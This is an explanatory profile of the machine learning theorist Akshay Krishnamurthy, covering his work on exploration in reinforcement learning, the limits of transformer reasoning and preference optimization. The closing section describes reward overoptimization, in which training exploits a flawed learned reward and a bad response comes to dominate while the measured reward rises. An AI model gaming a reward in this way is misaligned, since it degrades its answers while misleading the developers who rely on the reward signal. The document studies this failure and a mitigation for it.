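# Akshay Krishnamurthy on exploration, the limits of transformer reasoning, and preference optimization

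## Who is Akshay Krishnamurthy, and what did he show about exploration?

Akshay Krishnamurthy is a machine learning theorist at Microsoft Research in New York City. He mainly studies interactive learning, in which a learner's decisions determine what data it gets. In recent years he has also worked on transformers, the neural networks behind language models, and on training such models with imperfect rewards. He studied electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University under Aarti Singh. After a postdoctoral year at Microsoft Research in New York, he spent two years as an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, then returned to Microsoft. His title is senior principal research manager, according to his Microsoft Research biography and, as of July 2026, his own page. Nearly all his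 papers have several authors.

In *The End of AI Frontiers*, John Langford (2026) says Microsoft moved its AI Frontiers lab of about 50 people, some of them in New York, from Microsoft Research to its Microsoft AI division in early September. The lab's Microsoft Research page carries a notice of the move. Langford, a frequent co-author of Krishnamurthy's, left the company over it. His post does not mention Krishnamurthy, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint co-written by Krishnamurthy, still lists him at Microsoft Research NYC.

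Some of his work falls outside the subjects that follow. His doctoral research with Singh included adaptive sampling, such as filling in a large matrix by choosing which entries to measure based on those already measured. In 2017 he and six co-authors published a way to use old logs to estimate how well a new rule would choose a whole slate of recommendations, such as a ranked page of news stories. The same year he and four others posed an open problem about contextual bandits, which are one-step decisions where the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. They asked for "first-order" guarantees, which get tighter when the best available rule makes few errors. He and Dylan Foster took up the problem in a 2021 paper.

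Krishnamurthy has said little in public about AI safety. In a podcast interview that Microsoft Research (2020) released in June 2020, the host asked him what could go wrong once reinforcement learning left the laboratory. He named bias, safety and fairness, and said he was not an expert on any of them and would consult colleagues who were before deploying anything. Of HOMER, an exploration algorithm he had just helped design, he said, "I don't encourage anyone to deploy Homer anywhere!" He does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk, AI timelines or regulation.

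### The combination lock

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, sees what happens, and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps what it observes to an action. A language model is also a policy, since it maps a prompt to a response. The sample complexity of a method is the number of tries it needs before its policy reaches a given quality. Krishnamurthy complained in the podcast that the field's benchmarks put too much weight on the final policy and too little on how much experience it took to learn. In medicine or robotics, an agent may never get millions of practice runs.

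Suppose an agent faces a lock with 20 steps and two buttons at each step. Only one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences opens the lock and gives a reward of 1. The rest give 0, and the agent gets no feedback on its progress along the way. An agent that tries the sequences in turn needs about half a million attempts on average. Policy-gradient methods, which make small random changes to a policy and keep those that raise the reward, also struggle because they can't tell which changes help until the first success, since every change before then gets a reward of 0.

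Now suppose that after each press the agent can tell apart the lock's two possible states, "still right" and "already wrong", although it does not know which is which. It can replay the presses that lead to a given state, try a button it has not yet tried there, and note what comes next. The first step has one state and each of the other 19 has two, which makes 39 states and 78 pairs of state and button. The agent can therefore map the whole lock in at most 78 attempts. Ten more steps would multiply the number of attempts brute force needs by 1,024, but would add only 40 attempts to the mapping.

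Exploration here means choosing actions to gather informative data, not just repeating what already looks good. Most algorithms with proven guarantees explore through optimism. They treat untried options as if they might be good, so the agent tries them and either gets a good result or learns something. Pessimism suits an agent that has to work from a fixed dataset and cannot check its guesses. It discounts options with little data, so that an accidental overestimate does not determine what the agent chooses.

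The usefulness of a fixed record depends on its coverage, the probability that the data, or the starting model, gives to good behaviour. Random pressing produces the opening sequence with probability 1 in 1,048,576. For language models, Huang and colleagues take the inverse of the probability of an optimal response, which is the expected number of responses needed to get one, and average it over prompts. Krishnamurthy's later work applies these ideas to language models and uses optimism again in a training method called Exploratory Preference Optimization.

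The 78-attempt argument fails once the agent sees the lock through a camera. No two images are identical, so the agent sees each entry in its table of states and buttons only once and has to generalise. Krishnamurthy, borrowing a list from Langford, said in the podcast that a reinforcement learning algorithm needs three abilities: exploration, generalisation, and credit assignment, which is working out which of many decisions caused the result. Mature algorithms existed for any two of them. Policy-gradient methods, for example, assign credit and generalise but explore only locally. In his papers from 2016 to 2020, Krishnamurthy tried to achieve all three at once, with proofs.

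Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) gave a first positive answer in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the learned policy performs nearly as well as the best one.) They assumed that a small number of hidden states lies behind the observations and that some function in a known class can predict long-term reward from the current observation. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and does not depend on the number of different observations. However, the algorithm required deterministic hidden dynamics, so that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

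### Bellman rank and OLIVE

Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues removed that requirement in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016, presented at a conference in 2017). They needed another assumption in its place, because without one, learning with K actions and H steps can take on the order of K^H episodes, even when the set of candidate solutions is small by the standards of supervised learning. The lock with no visible states shows why. One candidate per possible code gives N = 2^20 candidates. In supervised learning, a data requirement that grows with log N would be small, since the natural logarithm of 2^20 is about 14. In the lock, each failed attempt rules out only one candidate.

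Their assumption concerns value functions. A value function f takes an observation and an action and predicts the total reward still to come. If f is correct, its prediction at one step equals, on average, the reward received there plus its prediction at the next step. The average Bellman error measures how far f departs from this:

E(f, π, h) = 𝔼[ f(xₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − f(xₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁) ]

The x, a and r are observations, actions and rewards. A policy π picks the actions before step h. At steps h and h+1 the agent follows f's greedy policy, which takes whatever action f rates highest. Each step h has a table with a row for every candidate f and a column for every candidate f′. Each entry is the Bellman error of f when the greedy policy of f′ brings the agent to step h. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the rest, and the Bellman rank M is an upper bound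 on the rank of all H tables.

At step h of the lock, the agent is in one of two states under any policy, so the average error of f is its error in each state weighted by the probability of being there. Each row of the table is therefore determined by two errors and each column by two probabilities, so the rank is at most 2 even if the table has a million rows and a million columns. This is still true when the agent sees camera images, because the rank depends on the hidden states. Jiang and colleagues prove similar bounds for several standard families of problems. In linear-quadratic control, which involves steering a system with d continuous coordinates, the rank is at most d² + 1.

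Their algorithm, OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination), starts with every candidate and repeats four operations.

1. Among the surviving candidates, choose the f that predicts the highest reward from the start of an episode, and run its greedy policy.
2. If the Bellman errors of f along the way add up to almost nothing, stop and return that policy.
3. Otherwise pick a step h where the error is large, and collect more episodes with the same policy but a random action at step h.
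4. From those episodes estimate the Bellman error of every surviving candidate at step h, and delete each one whose error exceeds a threshold.

The random action allows one batch of data to test all the candidates, including those whose greedy policies would have acted differently.

Ignoring sampling noise, OLIVE always stops with a policy at least as good as the correct function's. A correct function has no Bellman error anywhere, so OLIVE never deletes it. Each round, OLIVE tests the remaining function that predicts the highest reward. If that function's policy earns the predicted reward, it is at least as good as the correct function's policy, because the correct function predicted no more. If the policy earns less, the new data add a constraint at step h that is linearly independent of the earlier constraints at that step, and an M-dimensional space can hold only M such constraints. OLIVE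 therefore runs at most M rounds per step, or 40 in all for the lock. Without the optimistic choice, the agent could try one self-consistent but mediocre function after another.

When sampling noise is included, finding a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of M²H³K log(N/δ)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of possible observations, but it is useful only when the horizon is long. For the lock (M = 2, K = 2, ε = 1/2), ignoring δ and the constants, it gives about 3.5 million episodes at 20 steps, which is more than the roughly 1 million codes to try. At 40 steps it gives about 57 million episodes, compared with 1.1 trillion codes.

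### The computational obstacle

OLIVE goes through the candidate functions one by one, which is a worse problem than its constants because no one can enumerate the possible settings of a neural network. Jiang and colleagues called this the algorithm's biggest drawback and did not try to run OLIVE. One might hope to replace the enumeration with ordinary training, as practitioners do all the time.

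In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) showed that OLIVE cannot be run efficiently using standard optimisers, assuming P ≠ NP. They let an algorithm call three optimisers as "oracles" (a classifier, a linear-program solver and a least-squares regression) and counted it as efficient if polynomially many calls were enough. On problems small enough to write out as a table, all three optimisers run in polynomial time. But the first step in OLIVE's loop searches jointly over policies and values, subject to every constraint collected so far, and they proved this search NP-hard even on tabular problems. If polynomially many oracle calls were enough to run OLIVE, they would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

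The theorem does not rule out other algorithms, and the same paper introduces one, VALOR, for deterministic hidden dynamics. VALOR searches the tree of action sequences depth first. Before exploring below a state, it computes the highest and lowest values that the surviving functions allow for that state. If the two match, the agent has most likely learned the state's value by another route, and VALOR skips that branch. The two can also match by chance at a state the agent has never visited, so VALOR runs the policy it has found and compares the return with the predicted value. If the return falls short, the policy has a good chance of reaching states the search skipped, and VALOR resumes its search along the policy's paths. The sample bound grows as M³H⁸K/ε⁵, times the logarithm of the number of candidates. It grows much faster in H than OLIVE's bound, but VALOR can be built from optimisers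 that are available in practice.

### Block MDPs, PCID and HOMER

VALOR left random hidden dynamics unsolved. The next two algorithms handle them by assuming more about the observations. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a Block MDP, the agent never sees the state. There are few hidden states, each emits observations from its own distribution, and any single observation is enough to identify the state that produced it. The lock seen through a camera is a Block MDP with two hidden states per step and an unlimited supply of images. If the agent had the decoder, the function that maps an image to its hidden state, it could go back to the 78-attempt method.

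The difficulty is learning a decoder without labeled hidden states. In *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) do this by predicting backwards in time. Their algorithm, PCID (Policy Cover by Inductive Decoding), works forward through the episode. Suppose it already has a decoder for step h − 1 and knows how to reach each hidden state there. The agent visits those states, takes random actions, and records the observations at step h. The algorithm then trains a regression to predict, from each observation alone, the decoded state and action that came just before it.

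Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each pair of previous state and action. All observations from one hidden state share a list, because once the hidden state is known, the observation adds no information about how the agent got there. If the four pairs in the lock occur equally often, an image of "still right" gets probability 1 for the pair "still right, correct button" and 0 for the other three. An image of "already wrong" gets 0 for that pair and 1/3 for each of the others. There are only two lists, however varied the images, so grouping the observations by list recovers the two states. PCID then plans a route to each state and goes on to step h + 1.

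The number of samples PCID needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the horizon and the complexity of the class of decoders, with no explicit dependence on the number of possible observations. Du and colleagues' result relies on "identifiability assumptions". If the agent reaches two hidden states from the same predecessors in the same proportions, their lists are the same and PCID cannot tell them apart. In the podcast, Krishnamurthy described the experiments as a proof of concept on an environment that the team had made very hard to explore. Algorithms without exploration failed. An exploring algorithm with direct access to the hidden states did extremely well, and PCID was not much worse.

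PCID is fragile because each decoder trains on the output of the one before it, so mistakes accumulate. HOMER, from *Kinematic state abstraction and provably efficient rich-observation reinforcement learning* (2020) by Dipendra Misra, Mikael Henaff, Krishnamurthy and Langford, uses a different training task. It takes two real transitions, each an observation, an action and the next observation, and swaps their final observations to make two fake ones. A classifier that learns to separate real from fake has in effect learned the dynamics, and HOMER extracts a decoder from it without relying on the previous decoder. It discards that decoder before the next step and trains a new one. PCID also plans inside a learned model, so its plans go wrong when the model is wrong. HOMER instead trains policies directly on raw observations, using data that cover the states found so far.

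The "kinematic" in the title refers to the rule for merging states. HOMER's theory treats two states as one if the dynamics into and out of them are the same. Any policy that reaches one then also reaches the other, so merging them does not hurt exploration. This idea let the team drop some of the technical assumptions that PCID needed, and they found that PCID fails in practice when those assumptions do not hold.

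The team built a chain of about 100 actions and used it to compare HOMER with common methods. The best of these was a policy-search method with random network distillation, an add-on that rewards the agent for unfamiliar observations. Krishnamurthy recalled in the podcast that it got to "level twenty-five or thirty or something", while HOMER solved the chain. He called the experiment "relatively toy" and pointed out that HOMER was built for exactly this kind of problem. The result is good evidence that popular methods can fail at deep exploration, but we can't infer much from it about how HOMER would do on a task someone else had chosen.

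Krishnamurthy told Microsoft Research's interviewer that HOMER and PCID "don't really work in the real world" because they depend so heavily on the Block MDP, a structure the real world lacks. Many problems have hidden states that vary continuously, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, and a short list of discrete states cannot represent them. Proving that an algorithm is efficient requires some assumption. He was unsure whether theorists could keep widening a single assumption until it covered most applications, or would end up with separate assumptions and specialised algorithms for each type of application.

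### Weaker assumptions

Two later papers generalize this work. In the podcast Krishnamurthy mentioned a new proposal for a model "exponentially more expressive than the Block MDP". He probably meant the low-rank MDP of FLAMBE, an algorithm he published later in 2020 with Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade and Wen Sun. In a low-rank MDP, the probability of moving from observation x and action a to the next observation x′ is the inner product of two short vectors, φ(x, a) and μ(x′). In the simplest case, the action sends the agent to one of a few hidden factors, with probabilities that depend on x and a, and that factor emits the next observation. FLAMBE does not require a decoder that identifies the factor from the observation, so two factors may emit the same observation. Jiang and colleagues had already shown that such problems have low Bellman rank, so OLIVE could learn them from few episodes if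 it were practical to run. FLAMBE learns the vectors from data as it explores.

*Scalable online exploration via coverability* (2024), by Philip Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, drops the requirement that the dynamics factorise. An environment has high coverability when a single distribution of data can give reasonable weight to everything that any policy might reach. Block MDPs and low-rank MDPs with few actions have high coverability, but some environments outside both classes do too. In the lock, data spread evenly over the four pairs of state and button at each step give every pair at least a quarter of the weight that any policy could give it, whether the lock has 20 steps or 2,000.

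## What can a transformer compute, and where does it make errors?

Each press changes the lock's hidden state, and anyone who knows the code can track that state by applying one rule after each press. Language models also track a state when they follow a variable through a program or match brackets. But a transformer has no loop for applying a rule repeatedly, and since 2022 Krishnamurthy and his colleagues have studied what it does instead.

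A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a list of numbers for each, and processes these lists in layers. Each layer begins with attention, which scores every earlier token for each position, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. A small neural network then processes each position separately. The number of layers is called the model's depth. A 16-layer model does 16 rounds of computation in one pass, whether the input has 100 tokens or 100,000. A recurrent network updates its memory after each token, so it needs 100,000 rounds for 100,000 tokens.

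### Shortcuts

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this mismatch using semiautomata. (Krishnamurthy is one of the five authors.) A semiautomaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of inputs, and a rule δ that gives the next state:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here σₜ is the input at step t. The task is to output the state after each of T inputs.

The simplest interesting case is parity, which has two states, 0 and 1. An input of 1 flips the state and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged. On the inputs 1 0 1 1 0 1, a recurrent machine that starts at 0 goes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. A transformer can compute the last state in a single layer. Attention with equal weights gives the average of the inputs, 4/6. Multiplying by the length gives a count of 4, and the small network takes the remainder after division by 2, which is 0. The layer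 can compute the state at every position this way at once.

This works only because attention can average over tokens. If each attention head must pick exactly one token, a transformer of fixed depth cannot compute parity for every input length, according to the survey of earlier results in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026).

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than T. They also want the network's width to grow at most polynomially, since otherwise a huge lookup table would count. Their first theorem gives every semiautomaton a shortcut with depth of order log T. The construction combines functions instead of states. Each input is a function from states to states, which a table with |Q| entries can describe. One round merges neighbouring tables into tables for pairs of inputs, the next merges pairs into fours,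 and so on. About 10 rounds cover 1,024 inputs, and about 20 cover a million.

Many semiautomata don't need even that much. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 shows that any finite automaton can be broken into a sequence of simple components, roughly as a whole number can be factored into primes. Each component sees the input and the outputs of the components before it. Solvable semiautomata need only two kinds of component: counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory units that hold a value until something overwrites it. A single transformer layer can simulate either kind. The length of the sequence depends on the number of states but not on T, so a fixed depth is enough for inputs of any length. However, that depth is of order |Q|² log |Q|, and the width can grow exponentially or faster with |Q|, so the guarantee is of little practical use for machines with many states.

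Attention can sometimes solve a problem with fewer layers than this general construction. One example is a robot on a row of n cells with a wall at each end, which moves left or right unless a wall blocks it. The team found a two-layer solution for any n and T, if the network may use an operation called max-pooling. The network finds the last time the robot was at a wall, then uses the moves since then to work out its position.

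The term "solvable" comes from group theory and can be illustrated with a cup game. A ball sits under one of several cups, and each instruction swaps two of them. The game's semiautomaton is solvable with four cups but not with five. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth, polynomial width and logarithmic numerical precision can simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton on long inputs, unless TC⁰ = NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. In NC¹, the circuits' depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads only two inputs. David Barrington showed in 1986 that any NC¹ circuit can be rewritten as a long series of rearrangements of five objects. A fixed-depth transformer that could follow five cups through any series of swaps could therefore evaluate every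 such circuit.

Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but the question appears to be open as of December 2026. Related problems are being solved quickly. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. That result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it does not decide whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. The barrier is low in practice, because depth of order log T is enough to overcome it.

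### What training finds

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists, so Liu and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 semiautomata. Each was trained on at most a million random sequences of 100 inputs, far too few to memorise the task, since even two input symbols allow 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. For every semiautomaton, including the one built from rearrangements of five objects, at least one model got more than 99% of states right on new sequences of the same kind. The models had at most 16 layers for 100 inputs, so they cannot have been applying the rule once per layer. In the robot task, the team found attention heads that pick out the last visit to a wall, as in their two-layer construction.

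These figures are for the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as they went on. So the experiment shows that ordinary training can find shortcuts, but not that it does so reliably.

The shortcuts also failed when the inputs changed. The parity models were trained on sequences where each input had a 1/2 chance of being 1, and their accuracy fell as the test sequences moved away from that proportion, probably because the models count the ones and then look up whether that count is odd or even. The chance of 80 or more heads in 100 fair coin flips is less than one in a billion, so a training set of a million such sequences almost certainly has no example with 80 ones. Liu and colleagues checked accuracy against the number of ones and found the pattern they expected. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the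 position labels during training helped but did not fix this. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed perfectly accurate in all of these tests. It also learned the five-object task when most of the states were missing from the training data, a setting in which transformers could fail.

One remedy that worked was to train transformers to write the state after every input on a "scratchpad" and to bias their attention towards recent tokens. These models learned the step-by-step solution and handled both the shifted and the longer inputs. They were slower than shortcut models because they needed T sequential passes.

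The main objection to treating the theorems as limits on language models is that a model can write out its reasoning. It runs a new pass for each token and reads its own earlier output, so its number of sequential steps grows with what it writes. It can also write a short program and let a computer flip the bit a million times. Newer architectures bring some recurrence back into the network. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, for example, compares standard transformers with models that mix attention and DeltaNet, a type of recurrent layer, and proves that the mixed models can use shorter scratchpads.

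The objection is right. The depth theorems apply to a single pass through a fixed network, not to everything AI can do. Current AI systems prove major theorems, and Aaronson's post also reports that Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The remaining limits are how many passes a problem takes and how often a single pass goes wrong.

### Attention glitches

The parity models failed on counts that were not in their training data. The memory unit, the other component in the Krohn–Rhodes construction, fails less predictably. The same five authors (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studied it a year later in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, which tested whether transformers could remember a single bit.

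A flip-flop string alternates instructions and bits. After w (write), the bit goes into memory. After i (ignore), the bit is a distraction. After r (read), the bit has to match the one in memory. In the string

w 1 i 0 i 0 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0

the first read returns 1 and the second returns 0. The model's job is to fill in the bit after each r. Two layers with one attention head each are enough in principle, since all the model has to do is find the latest w and copy the bit beside it.

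The training strings had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions, of which about 10% were writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores. On new strings from the same mix, all but a few models, which had not finished learning, made no errors in 26,508 reads. The team then tested the models on two kinds of string that this mix could produce, but very rarely. "Sparse" strings were 98% ignores, so a write came about once in 100 instructions, compared with once in 10 during training. "Dense" strings were only 10% ignores, with a write about every second instruction. Each test set had roughly 350,000 reads.

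The transformers made scattered errors on both. The paper calls these attention glitches, meaning sporadic failures to retrieve the one earlier token that matters. The error rate varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seeds, and even between moments in the same run. The baseline transformer had 19 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps, while an LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for 500 steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because an LSTM's memory is built to hold on to one bit, but it does show that the task is easy and that the difficulty lies with the transformer.

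One possible cause is dilution. Suppose the right token's score is higher than every other token's by s, and the others are all equal. Among n tokens, the right one then gets a weight of

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

With s = 5, the right token gets 60% of the attention among 100 tokens but only 13% among 1,000. To keep 60% among 1,000 tokens, the advantage would have to rise to about 7.3. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network's weights and internal values are bounded, the scores are too, so no token can keep nearly all the attention as the input grows. Dilution does not always cause an error, because a small weight on the right token can still decide the answer if the ignored tokens add nothing to the average. The competing tokens that can cause errors are then other writes, which are common in dense strings.

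Forcing attention onto a single token creates a different problem, because the model can pick the wrong token. Krishnamurthy and his coauthors analysed a one-layer, one-head model whose position labels increase linearly. Its score for a pair of tokens includes a term proportional to the product of their positions. If the coefficient is positive, then in a long enough input the last token, an ignore, outscores the only write. If it is negative, an old write outscores a recent one. Only a coefficient of exactly zero works at every length, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce that value.

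The team trained 10,625 transformers, many of them to test fixes. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin, and 6 of 25 such runs had no detected errors. More data of the original kind and longer training helped much less, and tended to improve accuracy on sparse strings while reducing it on dense ones. Larger models were not consistently better. Randomly blanking half of the input features during training cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalizing spread-out attention also reduced errors on sparse strings, although the sharpened heads sometimes concentrated their attention on the wrong write. For dense strings, fixed position labels worked better than learned ones. None of these changes to the model or its training method reliably brought the errors to zero.

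Krishnamurthy and his coauthors suggest that glitches account for some hallucinations in language models, namely those where a model contradicts text it has just been given. This is still a hypothesis. They gave models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B a story version of the task, in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit, and accuracy fell as the text got longer. But those models are several generations old, and they could have failed for other reasons. They also argue that having a model write out its reasoning would not necessarily remove glitches, because a single written step may depend on retrieving the right token.

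### Errors that grow with length

Even rare errors matter in a long output. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 1,000-token outputs would be free of errors. The standard way to train language models is next-token prediction, in which the model learns to give high probability to each next token of existing text. Some researchers have concluded that compounding errors are a fundamental flaw of this method. Rohatgi, Block, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) examine this claim more precisely in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

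It depends on whether the model class, meaning everything the network could represent, contains the true distribution of texts. If it does, the error shrinks as the data grow, and the guarantee does not get worse with the length H of the output, provided the class itself does not get more complex. The trouble comes with misspecification, when no setting of the network matches the truth exactly. A small model that learns from a much stronger one is a typical case. Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance D², which is zero when two distributions are the same, and look for guarantees of the form

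D²(learned model, truth) ≤ C · D²(best model in the class, truth) + ε²

where ε² goes to zero with more data. The factor C is the price of misspecification. For ordinary next-token prediction it grows at least in proportion to H. Ignoring constants, if the best model in the class has an error of 0.0001, training on texts of 1,000 tokens may return one with an error of 0.1.

The data contain enough information to do better. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator keeps C constant however long the text is, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Krishnamurthy and his coauthors also made next-token prediction more robust, which brings C down to roughly H where it would otherwise be much larger. They then proved that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can make C grow more slowly than in proportion to H.

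An efficient algorithm of some other type might still avoid this barrier, so they looked at a simple class of models that combine fixed features linearly. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can get C close to constant even for this class. But when there are only two tokens, it is possible to do somewhat better. For any fixed K, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of about H/K, so more computation gives a smaller factor. These worst-case results don't measure how much error a particular language model accumulates.

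### Why reasoning models loop

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes repeat the same passage until they reach the length limit. This happens mostly at low temperature. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues, including Krishnamurthy, measured how often open models loop on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Their paper, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), was a spotlight at the ICML conference in 2026. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token passage appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the model whose outputs it was trained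 to imitate, looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped far more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as its teacher, so the researchers attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse this situation, although a model can also fail to learn something it has the capacity to represent.

To see how such errors turn into loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on a maze. A start node leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, the walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easier to learn than choosing the right path at the junction. If a model can't tell the five paths apart, its best prediction is to split the 0.7 evenly, which gives each path 0.14. Going back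 is then the most likely single move, so at temperature zero the model tends to shuttle between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, whereas choosing a path at random would reach it in 20%.

Loops also appeared in a second version of the task where nothing was hard to learn, because the walker picks a path at random and goes back only after reaching a dead end. A trained model's probabilities were slightly off, say 0.22 for one path and 0.18 for another, and they stayed off in the same direction on later visits. At temperature zero, the model kept choosing the most likely path and reached the goal 44% of the time. Copying its own last choice can't fully explain this repetition, because the second most likely path, which the model never chose, also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits.

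Raising the temperature helps in both cases, but by different amounts. In the second version, where the errors are small, accuracy rose to about 99% and the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. In a variant of the first, with some wrong turns added to the training examples, accuracy at temperature 1 was 72% and the walks were 2.7 times as long as necessary. The authors conclude that temperature is a stopgap when the errors are large. Changing the training data can help more. When the examples in the second version slightly favoured paths the walker had not yet tried, looping at temperature zero disappeared and accuracy reached 100%. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, after the authors fixed a bug and retrained the maze models.) The maze is much simpler than a mathematical argument, and the authors did not test whether the same change would stop a large reasoning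 model from looping.

Another proposal changes what the model has to predict. In the preprint *Next-latent prediction transformers learn compact world models*, Krishnamurthy and nine co-authors, including Langford, train a transformer to predict its own next latent as well as the next token. A latent is the model's internal representation of the text so far. This training pushes the transformer to keep a compact summary that it can update step by step, as a recurrent network such as the LSTM does by design.

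## How can a model learn from preferences when the learned reward is unreliable?

Next-token prediction trains a model to imitate text, both good and bad. To move the model towards good answers, developers show people, or another model, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Training on these choices is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Unlike the reward in a combination lock, which is always correct, the reward here is estimated from a limited number of comparisons, and training can exploit its errors. Krishnamurthy has worked on this problem with Foster, Audrey Huang, Tengyang Xie and others.

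### From comparisons to a loss

Most of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y). The chance that a person prefers y to y′ is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. In the classical method, developers first fit a reward model that makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. They then train the language model π to maximise

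average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model at the start of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, as the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's own responses. The number β sets the weight of this penalty.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

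Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why the formula is right, substitute it into the objective, which then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*) for any π. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is highest, at zero, when π equals π*. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to drop the separate reward model. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the loss is

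−log σ( β log[π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log[π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of y₊ and halves that of y₋. The implied reward gap is only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% preference. Even a moderate preference of 73% requires the odds between the two responses to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

A bad response might have a reference probability of 0.001 and a learned reward of 1, while every other response has a learned reward of 0. This mistake is easy to make because 500 pairs of responses from the reference model have a 37% chance of not including the bad one. With β = 0.1, the formula for π* multiplies the bad response's odds by e¹⁰, which raises its probability from 0.1% to about 96%. The average learned reward rises to about 0.96 while the responses get worse, which is called reward overoptimization.

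The KL penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The bad response has become 957 times as likely, but the logarithm of 957 is only 6.9, and the whole penalty is 0.64, less than the 0.96 gained in learned reward. The χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself. It is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses. With the same β, a χ² penalty on this shift would be about 46.

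Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added a χ² penalty to the KL penalty and repeated DPO's derivation. If z stands for π/π_ref, the algebra replaces log z in DPO's loss with

φ(z) = z + log z

Their method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), makes this change and also clips the reward differences to a fixed range. The method has to keep the logarithm because a χ² penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, and the reward then can't be recovered from the policy. Any positive weight on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

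In the example, φ for the bad response must exceed φ for the others by 1/β = 10. Since z is about 0.99 for the others, it is about 8.8 for the bad response, whose probability rises to only 0.9%. More generally, if rewards range from 0 to R, a response can become up to about e^(R/β) times as likely under KL regularization, while the limit under χPO is of order 1 + R/β.

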